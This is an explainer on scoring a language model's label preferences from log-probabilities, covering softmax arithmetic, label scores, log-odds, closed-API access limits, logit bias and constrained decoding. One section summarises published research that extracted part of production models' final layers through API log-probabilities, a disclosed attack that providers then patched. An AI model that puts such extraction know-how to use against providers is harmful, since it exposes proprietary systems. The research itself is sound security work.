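# Measuring a closed language model's preferences among answer labels from its output log-probabilities

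## Token probabilities and label preferences

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a separate step, the decoder, picks one. Researchers who evaluate these models often ask a question and allow only a few fixed answers, or labels, such as "agree" and "disagree" or the letters A to D. They can record just the label the model produces, or they can also use the probabilities to score how strongly the model favours one label over another. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can calculate this score with a little arithmetic. It is harder with commercial models that run on a company's servers, because the company decides which probabilities its customers see.

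### From a prompt to probabilities

Before the network processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. In *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, Krishnamurthy (2026) lists typical examples: the prefix "re", the root "happi", common words such as "the", and punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of tokens and sometimes of hundreds of thousands.

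The network turns the prompt's tokens into a list of numbers that represents the whole text so far. It then compares this list with a learned list for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields one raw score, the logit: the better the match, the higher the logit. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities. For a token i with logit zᵢ,

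pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that the user can usually change. Taking the exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through this calculation for a toy customer-service model with a four-token vocabulary. At T = 1, the exponentials of the four logits are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum, 19.125, gives the probabilities below. The log-probabilities are the natural logarithms of these probabilities.

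| Next token | Logit | Probability, T = 1 | Log-probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 0.5 | Probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 2.5 | 0.637 | −0.45 | 0.869 | 0.453 |
| escalate case | 1.35 | 0.202 | −1.60 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| ask to clarify | 1.0 | 0.142 | −1.95 | 0.043 | 0.214 |
| deny request | −1.0 | 0.019 | −3.95 | 0.001 | 0.079 |

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token at one position. A value of zero means the token is certain, and more negative values mean it is less likely. In an example from OpenAI's customer guide *Using logprobs* (2023), a small OpenAI model classified a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra as Technology, Politics, Sports or Art. The model gave "Art" a log-probability of −0.028, which is a probability of 97.2%, and "Sports" a log-probability of −4.278,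 which is 1.4%.

Log-probabilities are convenient because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. At T = 1, the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities also equals the gap between their logits, because softmax divides every token's exponential by the same total. In the table, the logits 2.5 and 1.35 differ by 1.15, and so do the log-probabilities −0.45 and −1.60. An evaluator who has only log-probabilities can therefore compare tokens as well as one who has the logits. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on this to recover a model's distribution over ratings from 0 to 5.

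Temperature widens or narrows those gaps. Halving T doubles the gap between the top two tokens to 2.3, and doubling T halves it to about 0.58. Temperature changes the probabilities but not their ranking, so a graded score means little unless the evaluator also reports the temperature. The usual choice is T = 1, which leaves the logits as they are. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so software that offers that setting normally picks the most likely token each time.

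After the decoder picks a token, it appends the token to the text, and the network computes new probabilities for the next position. Generating a sentence takes many such steps.

### Supplied text and generated text

The network can assign a probability to a text it did not write. This takes little computation because a single pass over the text yields a full set of predictions at every position, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. An evaluator can feed in a finished sentence and look up, at each point, the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next.

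These are input-token probabilities, the probabilities a model gives to text that the evaluator supplies. Output-token probabilities are for the positions that the model fills itself. The same network and softmax formula produce both. An evaluator can get input-token probabilities for any string, including an answer that the model would almost never write. Output-token probabilities exist only at positions that generation has reached, and they depend on the tokens the model has already written. If a model opens its reply with "That is a difficult question", the next probabilities are for the word after "question", which doesn't help an evaluator compare "agree" with "disagree".

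### Scoring any label with open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers inside the network, and with these an evaluator can score any label directly. The procedure that Biderman and colleagues set out goes as follows. Place the label after the prompt and drop the label's last token, since nothing after it needs predicting. Run the network once over the result. At each position where a label token belongs, read off that token's log-probability, and add these up. For a label made of tokens t₁ to tₘ,

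p(label | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × p(tₘ | prompt, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is conditional on the prompt and on the part of the label that comes before it.

Labels of several tokens are common. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), simulated personas judge claims with the labels SUPPORTS and REFUTES, which the tokenizer of the underlying Llama models splits into "S", "UPPORT", "S" and into "REF", "UTES". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives "REF" a probability of 0.30 after the prompt, and "UTES" a probability of 0.90 after "REF". Then

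p(REFUTES) = 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27

or, in logarithms, −1.204 − 0.105 = −1.309. Now let "S" have a probability of 0.35, "UPPORT" after it 0.60, and the closing "S" 0.99. The product is 0.208. "S" beats "REF" as a first token, yet REFUTES is the more probable label, because "S" can also begin other words. The study did run into such reversals, though rarely, and recorded first-token probabilities separately so that it could check for them.

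Long labels also tend to score lower than short ones, whatever they mean, because every extra token adds a negative number to the sum. Biderman and colleagues list several corrections: dividing the log-probability by the label's length in tokens or bytes, or subtracting the log-probability that the same label gets after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:". *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics with three options per question, divides by length, while Ding (2026), in *JET*, does not. The choice matters because a corrected score is no longer the log-probability that the model would write the label.

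Two smaller problems can also distort label probabilities. "1" is also the beginning of "12", so the apparent probability of "1" includes cases where the model would go on to write "12". *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which scores totals from 0 to 24, set out to correct this by multiplying by the probability that the next token is not a digit. If the prompt ends in a space, the tokenizer may split the label in a way that was rare in the model's training data, so Biderman and colleagues move the space from the end of the prompt to the start of the label.

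Single-token labels avoid most of this, which is one reason evaluators like letters and digits. They also require less computation, since one pass over the prompt gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at the answer position, including all the single-token labels.

### The label score and the log-odds

The probability of one label on its own is hard to interpret. A figure of 0.06 sounds low, but it may be three times that of the only alternative. Evaluators therefore rescale over the allowed labels. The label score is

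score(label) = p(label) / Σ p(allowed labels)

so the scores for one prompt sum to one. In Ding's example, two candidates with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 get scores of 0.75 and 0.25. In the invented case above, REFUTES scores 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.208), or about 0.56.

The score depends on the list of labels. Adding a third label, or listing the same one twice under different names, changes every label's share. Rescaling also hides the labels' total probability. Ding's two labels hold 8%, and the other 92% went to text that was not an allowed answer. By contrast, in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), four models rated patients' diabetes risk as HIGH or LOW, and the two labels held at least 98% of the probability on every prompt. A score of 0.75 describes most of what the model would do in a case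 like that, but only a small part of what it would do in Ding's.

Liu and colleagues counted several spellings as one label, adding up the probabilities of "HIGH", "High" and "high", each with and without a leading space. This is sensible, but the label with the highest total may not be the one the model would print. In the depression study's example, a label with two spellings at 0.25 each scores higher than a label with one spelling at 0.40, but a decoder that always takes the most likely token would print the spelling at 0.40.

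For comparing two labels there is also the log-odds, the log-probability of one minus that of the other:

log-odds(A over B) = log p(A) − log p(B)

A log-odds of zero means that A and B are equally probable, a positive value means that A is more probable, and a negative value means that B is. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses log-odds on 192 short passages to compare an object's starting location, such as a box, with its final location. When A and B are the only labels, score(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)), so the two measures rank prompts identically and differ only in scale.

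The table shows both measures for a model that must answer "agree" or "disagree" and gives no probability to anything else.

| p(agree) | p(disagree) | Answer at temperature zero | Label score for "agree" | Log-odds, "agree" over "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | disagree | 0.49 | −0.04 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | agree | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | agree | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | agree | 0.999 | 6.91 |

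A 51–49 split and a 99–1 split produce the same answer, so an evaluator who keeps only the answer would call those two models identical. That evaluator would also report a small change from 49% to 51% as a complete reversal. In the last two rows, going from 99% to 99.9% barely moves the label score, but it makes "disagree" about ten times less likely and raises the log-odds by 2.3. Log-odds therefore suit cases where a model is nearly certain and the evaluator wants to know whether a change of prompt made it more certain. The label score is easier to read as a share.

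### What evaluators do with graded scores

People answer opinion surveys differently, so *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) corrects a model's probabilities over the option letters for overconfidence and uses them to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option. In bias tests, a model's bias may be too slight to change which word it writes, and *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) records the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" as well as counting how often the model writes each one. In automated grading, a probability-weighted average of the possible marks can separate two essays that would otherwise get the same mark. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) use this method to score learners' English with GPT-4.1 and two open models in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*.

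Grading also provides some of the best evidence that the extra detail is useful. If a model puts 60% on a grade of 7 and 40% on 8, the average is 7.4. If the 40% is on 6 instead, the average is 6.6, but the most likely grade is still 7. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether such differences track human judgement. They had four models compare pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. The average was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons of the two methods. When GPT-4o graded each response separately from 1 to 9, the most likely grades tied in 17% of the pairs on one benchmark. The average was 72% accurate on those tied pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

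Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, have a more practical reason: they use the label score for YES to rank all the solutions for human review. They ask a model whether its own solution to a mathematics problem is correct, YES or NO, and have a person check the least certain solutions. If the reviewer has time for only one solution in twenty and the model answers NO for more than that, the verdicts alone don't show which of those to check.

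With open weights, an evaluator can easily compute the probability of a chosen word, such as "disagree", after a given prompt. Closed commercial services don't offer this. Many return no log-probabilities at all, and OpenAI's guide describes a service that returns them only for the tokens the model generates and a few of the most likely alternatives at each position. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* therefore ranks the supplied answers by probability for open models and uses the written answers of closed ones. To get a graded score from a closed model, an evaluator has to make it answer with a label at a known position, then read the label's probability from whatever log-probabilities the service reports there.

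## What closed services let an evaluator see

Closed services have sometimes reported the probability of text supplied by the user. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, its completion service took a passage and continued it. An option called echo returned the prompt along with the continuation, and another called logprobs attached a log-probability to each returned token. An evaluator who turned on both and requested a continuation of zero tokens got log-probabilities for the prompt only. They could therefore score "agree" and "disagree" after any question, as they could with open weights.

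Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Its *Azure OpenAI Service REST API reference* describes a completion service from the period when most models could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. Users could set the temperature, and Microsoft described zero as "arg max sampling", meaning that the model always takes the most likely token. They could also set a logit bias, a number added to a chosen token's logit to make the model more or less likely to write it.

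### From prompt scoring to short lists

In March 2023 OpenAI released a second service, for the model behind ChatGPT, that took a conversation as input and returned a reply without log-probabilities. That July it announced that it would retire the older completion models, and it shut them down on January 4, 2024. Their replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, still continued text, but OpenAI blocked requests that combined echo with log-probabilities, so evaluators could no longer score their own text with OpenAI's main models.

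Log-probabilities returned in December 2023, when OpenAI added them to the chat service, but only for output tokens. A user who switches them on gets one for each token of the reply, and can also ask for a top-k list, the k most likely tokens at each position with their log-probabilities. The list was at first limited to five tokens per position. The limit is now 20, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the service. OpenAI warns that the list may be shorter than requested. The same page gives a range of 0 to 2 for temperature and −100 to 100 for logit bias.

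None of the options on that page returns log-probabilities for text in the prompt, so an evaluator learns the probability of "disagree" only if the word appears in the top-k list at the position where the model answers. That list holds at most 20 tokens, whereas open weights would give probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

### What log-probabilities give away

Providers have a security reason to return only a few log-probabilities. In March 2024, two research groups showed that outsiders could use these outputs to learn private facts about a model's architecture. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. This layer compares the network's internal list of numbers with a learned list for each token. The same group also worked out the length of gpt-3.5-turbo's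 internal list and estimated that extracting that model's final layer would cost under $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated the same length at about 4,096.

The final layer is a small part of a network, and nobody could rebuild gpt-3.5-turbo from it. But the length of the internal list is a clue to a model's size, which companies treat as a trade secret. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response.

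OpenAI's change affected evaluators directly. Until then, the log-probabilities it returned included any logit bias the user had set. Someone who wanted to compare two unlikely labels could give both the same large bias, which lifted them into the top-k list. Because the bias was equal, it cancelled out in the log-odds:

(z_A + b) − (z_B + b) = z_A − z_B

where z_A and z_B are the labels' logits and b is the bias. After the 2024 change, the bias still influenced which token the model wrote, but the returned log-probabilities no longer reflected it. A label too unlikely to make the list now stays off it, whatever bias the user sets. Logit bias can still restrict a model to a few allowed answers, but it no longer reveals how probable the other answers were.

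Companies probably also hide probabilities to slow down imitators. A developer who trains a small model to copy a large one learns more from the large model's probabilities than from its answers, because the probabilities also show which other answers were plausible. This gives companies a motive to hide them even if they reveal nothing about architecture. This explanation is an inference from how such training works, whereas the 2024 disclosures led the companies to make changes.

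### Reasoning models

Access narrowed again with reasoning models, which write intermediate reasoning before the visible answer. Microsoft's instructions for OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, list temperature, log-probabilities, top-k lists and logit bias as unsupported. An evaluator of those models could see only the written answer.

OpenAI later reopened part of this access. Its recent models have a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and some of them accept the value "none". According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and log-probability settings only when reasoning effort is "none", its default. At any other level, requests that include them return an error. The original GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano reject these settings altogether.

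OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives a similar rule for the next generation. Users must remove temperature and log-probability settings from a request unless effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. GPT-6.1 Terra defaults to "medium", so an evaluator who wants its log-probabilities has to set effort to "none" and request them.

The rule can also change between versions of seemingly the same model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the release of GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. An evaluator who switched from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol during a study would have lost the "none" setting and therefore the log-probabilities. For GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, OpenAI does not allow log-probabilities or custom temperatures at all.

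OpenAI gives no reason for these rules in its GPT-6 guide. Protecting the architecture might explain why the most capable GPT-6 model doesn't allow log-probability requests while some others do, but not why a single model accepts them at "none" and rejects them at "low". That difference may arise because the probability of a visible answer depends on the reasoning before it, which OpenAI keeps hidden. Log-probabilities could reveal something about that reasoning, and customers would also find them harder to interpret.

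Even at "none", a model may accept a request for log-probabilities and still not return a usable list. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one tester reported getting lists of up to five candidates from GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a single candidate but gave a server error when the tester asked for two or more. A single candidate is little use for comparing labels because it gives only the probability of the label the model wrote. Another user later found that GPT-5.4 worked with a list of 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

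Some failures in the thread produced no error message. If a request set the length of the list but omitted the separate instruction to include log-probabilities, it succeeded but returned none. One user also suspected that the newer models might accept a temperature setting and then ignore it. That would be more serious, because an evaluator might report results at temperature zero when the model had run at its default temperature.

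These tests predate GPT-6. OpenAI's wording implies that GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna return log-probabilities at "none". Given what happened with GPT-5.2, though, evaluators should send a trial request for 20 candidates and count how many are returned before designing a study that relies on them.

The same goes for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. OpenAI's changelog entry for the release mentions changes to how the models handle instructions and edited conversations, but not temperature or log-probabilities. The sample reply from GPT-6.2 Astra in the chat reference has an empty log-probability field, but the sample request didn't enable log-probabilities, so the empty field doesn't show whether the model can return them.

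### Google, Anthropic and the position in late 2026

Google began offering log-probabilities later than OpenAI, in July 2025. Developers could get them for up to 20 candidates at each output position from Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. As with OpenAI's chat service, they covered only text the model had written. In 2026 users reported that log-probabilities were unavailable for Gemini 3 and later models. Users can still set Gemini 3's temperature, though Google recommends the default of 1.

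Anthropic's service returns no log-probabilities for its Claude models, for either the prompt or the output. Users could once set the temperature to zero to see Claude's most likely answer. Since Claude Opus 4.7, the service has rejected any temperature other than the default, so each response is a single draw from the model's distribution over answers. An evaluator can estimate the probabilities by repeating the question many times.

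The table sets out the main cases. "Default only" means that the user cannot choose a temperature.

| Provider and models | Prompt probabilities | Output log-probabilities | Longest top-k list | Temperature | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | None | Default only | Varies by model |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | No | Allowed at effort "none" | 20 | 0 to 2, at effort "none" | Varies by model |
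| OpenAI: GPT-5.2 | No | Allowed at effort "none" | 20, but users met errors above 1 | 0 to 2, at effort "none" | Varies by model |
| Microsoft: OpenAI's early reasoning models | No | No | None | Default only | No |
| Google: Gemini models before Gemini 3, on Vertex AI | No | Yes | 20 | 0 to 2 | No |
| Google: Gemini 3 and later | No | Refused, according to users | None | Adjustable, but Google advises 1 | No |
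| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 and later | No | No | None | Default only | No |

The logit bias entries for OpenAI are vague because OpenAI's documentation is vague. The chat reference includes the option, with a warning that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. Logit bias is not on the list of settings that GPT-6 users must remove, which suggests that some of these models accept it. Here too, the only safe way to find out is to send a trial request.

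No row in the table shows access to prompt probabilities, and access to output log-probabilities is worst for the newest and most capable models. OpenAI's changelog lists GPT-6 Astra under the chat service and the newer Responses API but not under the old completion service, so an evaluator probably can't avoid the restrictions by using the old service. Someone who wants a graded score from OpenAI's log-probabilities has to use a less capable or older model with its reasoning switched off. The result may not hold for GPT-6 Astra, or even for the same model when it reasons first, as GPT-6.1 Terra does by default.

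### Services that return a probability directly

In October 2026 OpenAI began selling a different kind of access through its Decisions API, a service for questions with a fixed set of answers. The API opened as a beta on October 6. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), it became generally available on October 22 and runs on GPT-6 Luna. The user supplies a question, the allowed answers and some context. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports that the service can estimate the probability that a condition is true, choose one of several options or rate something against a scale.

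The first type looks much like a label score for "yes", which measures how likely a model is to write "yes" rather than "no". However, the Decisions API estimates how likely it is that the answer is yes. The two values may be close for a factual question. But for a question such as whether a speaker sounds lazy, an evaluator studying bias wants to know what the model tends to say, and a service built to estimate the truth may behave differently from the chat model that people use.

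The numbers may also be too coarse for some purposes. In an example from *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and the service returned a probability of 0.0. That answer is sensible, but an evaluator can't calculate log-odds from it, because zero has no logarithm, or tell whether a change to the question made the model slightly less sure.

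Other companies sell similar "decision models". In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) tested six of them, including OpenAI's, on 100 records of an AI agent that handled apartment rentals, which people had already labelled. Each model estimated the probability that a record contained an error. OpenAI's model was the best at separating the good records from the bad ones.

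Husain and Saha warn against reading the scores as literal probabilities, though. They imagine a model that gives every faulty record 0.40 and every sound one 0.10. It ranks the records perfectly but would catch no errors at the usual cut-off of 0.50. An evaluator can use scores like these to compare prompts, but would need labelled examples before reading 0.40 as a 40% chance.

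## Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers

Evaluators can get a label at a known position in four ways, from loosest to strictest: ask for one in the prompt, end the prompt with an answer stem that stops where the label should begin, raise the labels' logits with a logit bias, or have the service block any token that doesn't fit a required format. Instructions and answer stems change the prompt, and therefore the probabilities the network computes, while logit bias and blocking change only which tokens the decoder can pick.

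### Instructions and answer stems

The loosest restriction is a sentence in the prompt such as "Answer with a single letter, A or B." A model trained to follow instructions will usually put most of its probability on the labels named in the prompt. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a tester asked a model to classify a document as one of ten types, including "report", "article" and "blog". The prompt listed the types, showed a sample reply for each, and told the model to pick one at random because there was no document. The model gave "article" 67.7% of the probability and "blog" 32.0%, a total of 99.7%, even though nothing enforced the format.

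The model can also ignore the instruction and open with "The answer is A", which puts the label three tokens later than expected.

An answer stem is unfinished text for the model to continue, such as "Answer:" or "This person is". Evaluators often combine it with an instruction. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell plausible sentences from implausible ones by showing each model two sentences, asking for "1" or "2", and ending the prompt with "Answer:". If the service only continues text, the next token should then be the label.

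Stems work less well in chat services. The service puts markers around the user's message, and the model starts a new reply after them, so it may repeat "Answer:" or write a full sentence. The wording of the stem also matters. After "This person is", the model splits probability between the label "lazy" and words like "a", "very" and "not", which could begin answers that mean much the same thing.

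### Logit bias on the labels

To use logit bias, the evaluator looks up each label's token ID and sends the IDs with a bias for each. According to OpenAI, a bias between −1 and 1 has a mild effect, while −100 should ban a token and 100 should force the model to choose it.

Suppose the labels have a total probability of C, and the evaluator gives each of them the same bias b. At T = 1, the probability of label i becomes

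p′ᵢ = exp(b) pᵢ / (exp(b) C + 1 − C)

Suppose two labels have probabilities 0.06 and 0.02, so their total, C, is 0.08. Adding a bias of 5 to each label raises the total from 8% to about 93%, and a bias of 10 raises it to 99.95%. With a bias of 100, the decoder will practically never produce anything else. The first label remains three times as likely as the second because both get the same bias.

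The bias applies at every position, including those after the answer. A model with a bias of 100 on two labels would keep writing them, so the evaluator should limit the reply to one token.

Spelling is a common source of error. OpenAI warns that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits into tokens, and that token IDs differ between models. An evaluator who wants to allow both "Yes" and "yes" therefore needs an entry for each. Some labels take more than one token. In the document test, the tester's script had to use "th" for "thesis" and "white" for "whitepaper". A bias on "th" also affects any other word whose tokens include it.

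A service may also ignore the bias without reporting an error. The same tester put a bias of −100 on "blog", told the model to answer "blog", and got "blog". The tester later found that the bias worked only if the request set neither temperature nor top_p, another sampling option, which would prevent evaluators from combining a restricted answer with temperature zero. This is one user's experience, but evaluators can check for the problem by banning an obvious answer and seeing whether it still appears.

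Some models support only some of the settings an evaluator needs. A user in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, found that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit bias but rejected requests for log-probabilities. An evaluator could restrict that model's answers but couldn't use log-probabilities to score them.

### Why blocking leaves the log-odds unchanged

Blocking a token is the same as setting its logit to minus infinity, which makes its exponential zero. Suppose the decoder blocks everything except a set S of single-token labels. Before blocking, at T = 1, the probability of label i is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. After blocking, the sum runs only over the labels:

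qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ∈S exp(zⱼ) = Z pᵢ / Σⱼ∈S Z pⱼ = pᵢ / C

where C is again the labels' total probability. Blocking divides every label's probability by the same number, which cancels when the evaluator compares two labels:

log q_A − log q_B = (log p_A − log C) − (log p_B − log C) = log p_A − log p_B

The new probability qᵢ is also the label score. An evaluator who can see the log-probabilities of all the labels can therefore do the division without blocking anything, and will also know C. Blocking is more useful when a service returns only the written answer, because it makes every reply one of the labels.

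Adding an instruction has a different effect, because the network computes new logits for the new prompt. In a hypothetical example, a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.06 and "disagree" 0.02 after a bare question, for log-odds of 1.10. With "Reply agree or disagree" added, the probabilities become 0.50 and 0.45, for log-odds of 0.11. Both probabilities rise, but by different factors. The evaluator can't calculate the first pair from the second, so the new score applies only to the question and instruction together.

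The instruction can have a large effect on the answer. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, a working paper since revised with newer models, Mohammadi (2024) asked four open models to choose between products such as flights. He divided the credit for each answer among the pieces of the prompt, based on how much each piece moved the log-odds when added to different subsets of the other pieces. For one model, Muse Glimmer, the most influential piece of a question about two flights was the "B" in "Answer with a single letter, A or B." The two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the credit. But this method averages over many prompts that are missing most of their words, and a price means little without that context. Removing a price from the complete question moved the answer several times as much as the price's share of the credit would suggest.

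### Schemas and grammars

The strictest method is constrained decoding. The evaluator sends a formal description of the permitted outputs, and at each step the decoder blocks every token that cannot lead to one of them. The description may be a schema, which lists the fields of a data record and their permitted values, or a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid text.

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, explains how to restrict a model's answers using JSON, a common text format for data. The evaluator lists the labels as the only permitted values of a field. The model must then reply with a record such as {"answer": "agree"}, so the label comes after a few tokens of punctuation and field name. The model fills in the fields in the schema's order. If an "explanation" field comes before "answer", the label's probability depends on the explanation the model has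 just written.

A fixed format makes it easier to find the label and separate its log-probabilities from those of the rest of the reply. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small open model answer questions in a set format, mostly about short passages, and used its log-probabilities to predict which answers were correct. They measured the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. This chance was 0.80 when they scored answers by the average log-probability over the answer field, and 0.64 when they averaged over the whole reply, including the punctuation and a longer explanation.

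OpenAI says that Structured Outputs always follows the schema, except when the model refuses or its reply reaches the length limit. But *API Chat Completions issue*, a forum post, reports that in the Chat Completions API, GPT-5.5 wrote the fields in the wrong order, and in the newer Responses API, it added stray quotation marks that broke the format. The wrong order could spoil a study without causing an error, because the model would choose its label before writing the explanation meant to inform it.

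### Labels of more than one token

The argument about log-odds holds for a single token position. If a label takes several tokens, blocking disallowed tokens at each step can change which label is most probable.

Suppose the permitted answers are "yes" and "not sure". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "not" a probability of 0.5. After "not", it gives "sure" a probability of only 0.2, because it would usually write "not really" or "not at all". The whole label "not sure" therefore has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

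With blocking, the first token is "yes" with probability 0.4 / 0.9 or "not" with probability 0.5 / 0.9. After "not", only "sure" is allowed, so it follows with probability 1.

| Method | "yes" | "not sure" | Log-odds, "yes" over "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole labels, before rescaling | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| Whole labels, rescaled | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| Blocking at each step | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.22 |

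The model gives "yes" four times the probability of "not sure", but blocking makes "not sure" the more likely answer because it receives all the probability that belonged to "not really" and "not at all". At temperature zero, the decoder would write "not sure" every time.

Single-token labels avoid this problem because the choice is complete after one position. If longer labels are unavoidable, they should at least begin with different tokens. An evaluator can't distinguish "not sure" from "not true" at the first position, and if a closed model writes "yes", the service doesn't return probabilities for the tokens that would have followed "not". The distortion remains even when the first tokens differ, as with "yes" and "not sure".

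Letters and digits are usually single tokens, although models may favour some letters regardless of what they stand for. Whole words can work too, but the evaluator should check them with the tokenizer in the form the model will write. The same label may be tokenized differently after a quotation mark in a JSON record than after a space in a sentence.

### Research on the distortion

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* with strings of zeros and ones. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time when it could answer freely. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1, and only 30% of the model's strings ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and once it had written a 0, the decoder forced it to finish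 00000.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the model has no preference among the strings. The grammar allows 17 strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%, but blocking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

The correct calculation also takes into account what the model would do next. Let h be the probability that the model, left alone, would finish with a permitted answer. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the exact probability of a token t is

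p(t) × h(after t) / h(before t)

In the "not sure" example, h is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the model writes anything and 0.2 after it writes "not". The corrected probability of "not" is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.2, which matches the score for the whole label. Ordinary blocking checks only whether a permitted answer is still possible, so it treats a 20% chance of finishing with one the same as a certainty.

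For a grammar with very many valid outputs, calculating h exactly takes too much computation. Park and colleagues estimate it with a method called ASAp, which generates many outputs and records how much probability the decoder blocked. The estimates eventually converge on the right distribution, but this can take a long time. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, tried ASAp on test scripts for a database program. After 100 samples, its outputs were further from the correct distribution than those of ordinary blocking. Their own method starts with a valid output, rewrites part of it, and uses the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. It also converges on the correct distribution, and in their tests it got closer than ASAp or ordinary blocking.

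Özgü and colleagues instead train a small program on 1,000 unrestricted outputs for each grammar to estimate h. The program then adjusts the model's probabilities as the model writes. On average, the resulting distribution was four to five times closer to the correct one than with ordinary blocking, as measured by KL divergence. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

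*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model to write better answers under a grammar. On three tasks, this raised the quality of the model's most likely outputs by an average of 9.8 points. The training is useful for someone building an application, but an evaluator who used it would no longer be measuring the original model.

Most of this work deals with code and other long outputs. A short list of labels is much easier to handle, because an evaluator with open weights can compute the probability of every label by multiplying its token probabilities. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) lists finite sets of outputs among the cases that can be solved exactly. It warns that the distortion directly affects anyone who needs reliable probabilities from a restricted model.

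With a closed model, the evaluator usually can't see the probabilities needed for that calculation. A slower but still exact method is to let the model answer freely many times and keep only the replies that match a label. In the "not sure" example, half the replies would count, and about 80% of those would be "yes". Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found this method impractical for their database scripts, because only 2 of 500 free outputs were valid.

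### Answers that a restriction hides

The best reply may not be one of the labels. In another invented example, a model is asked whether it is ever right to break a promise, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.20, "no" 0.05, and replies that begin "It depends" the remaining 0.75. Blocking the other replies raises "yes" to 0.80 and "no" to 0.20, the same result as if the model always answered yes or no. Blocking also hides refusals, requests for more information, and answers that the evaluator forgot to include.

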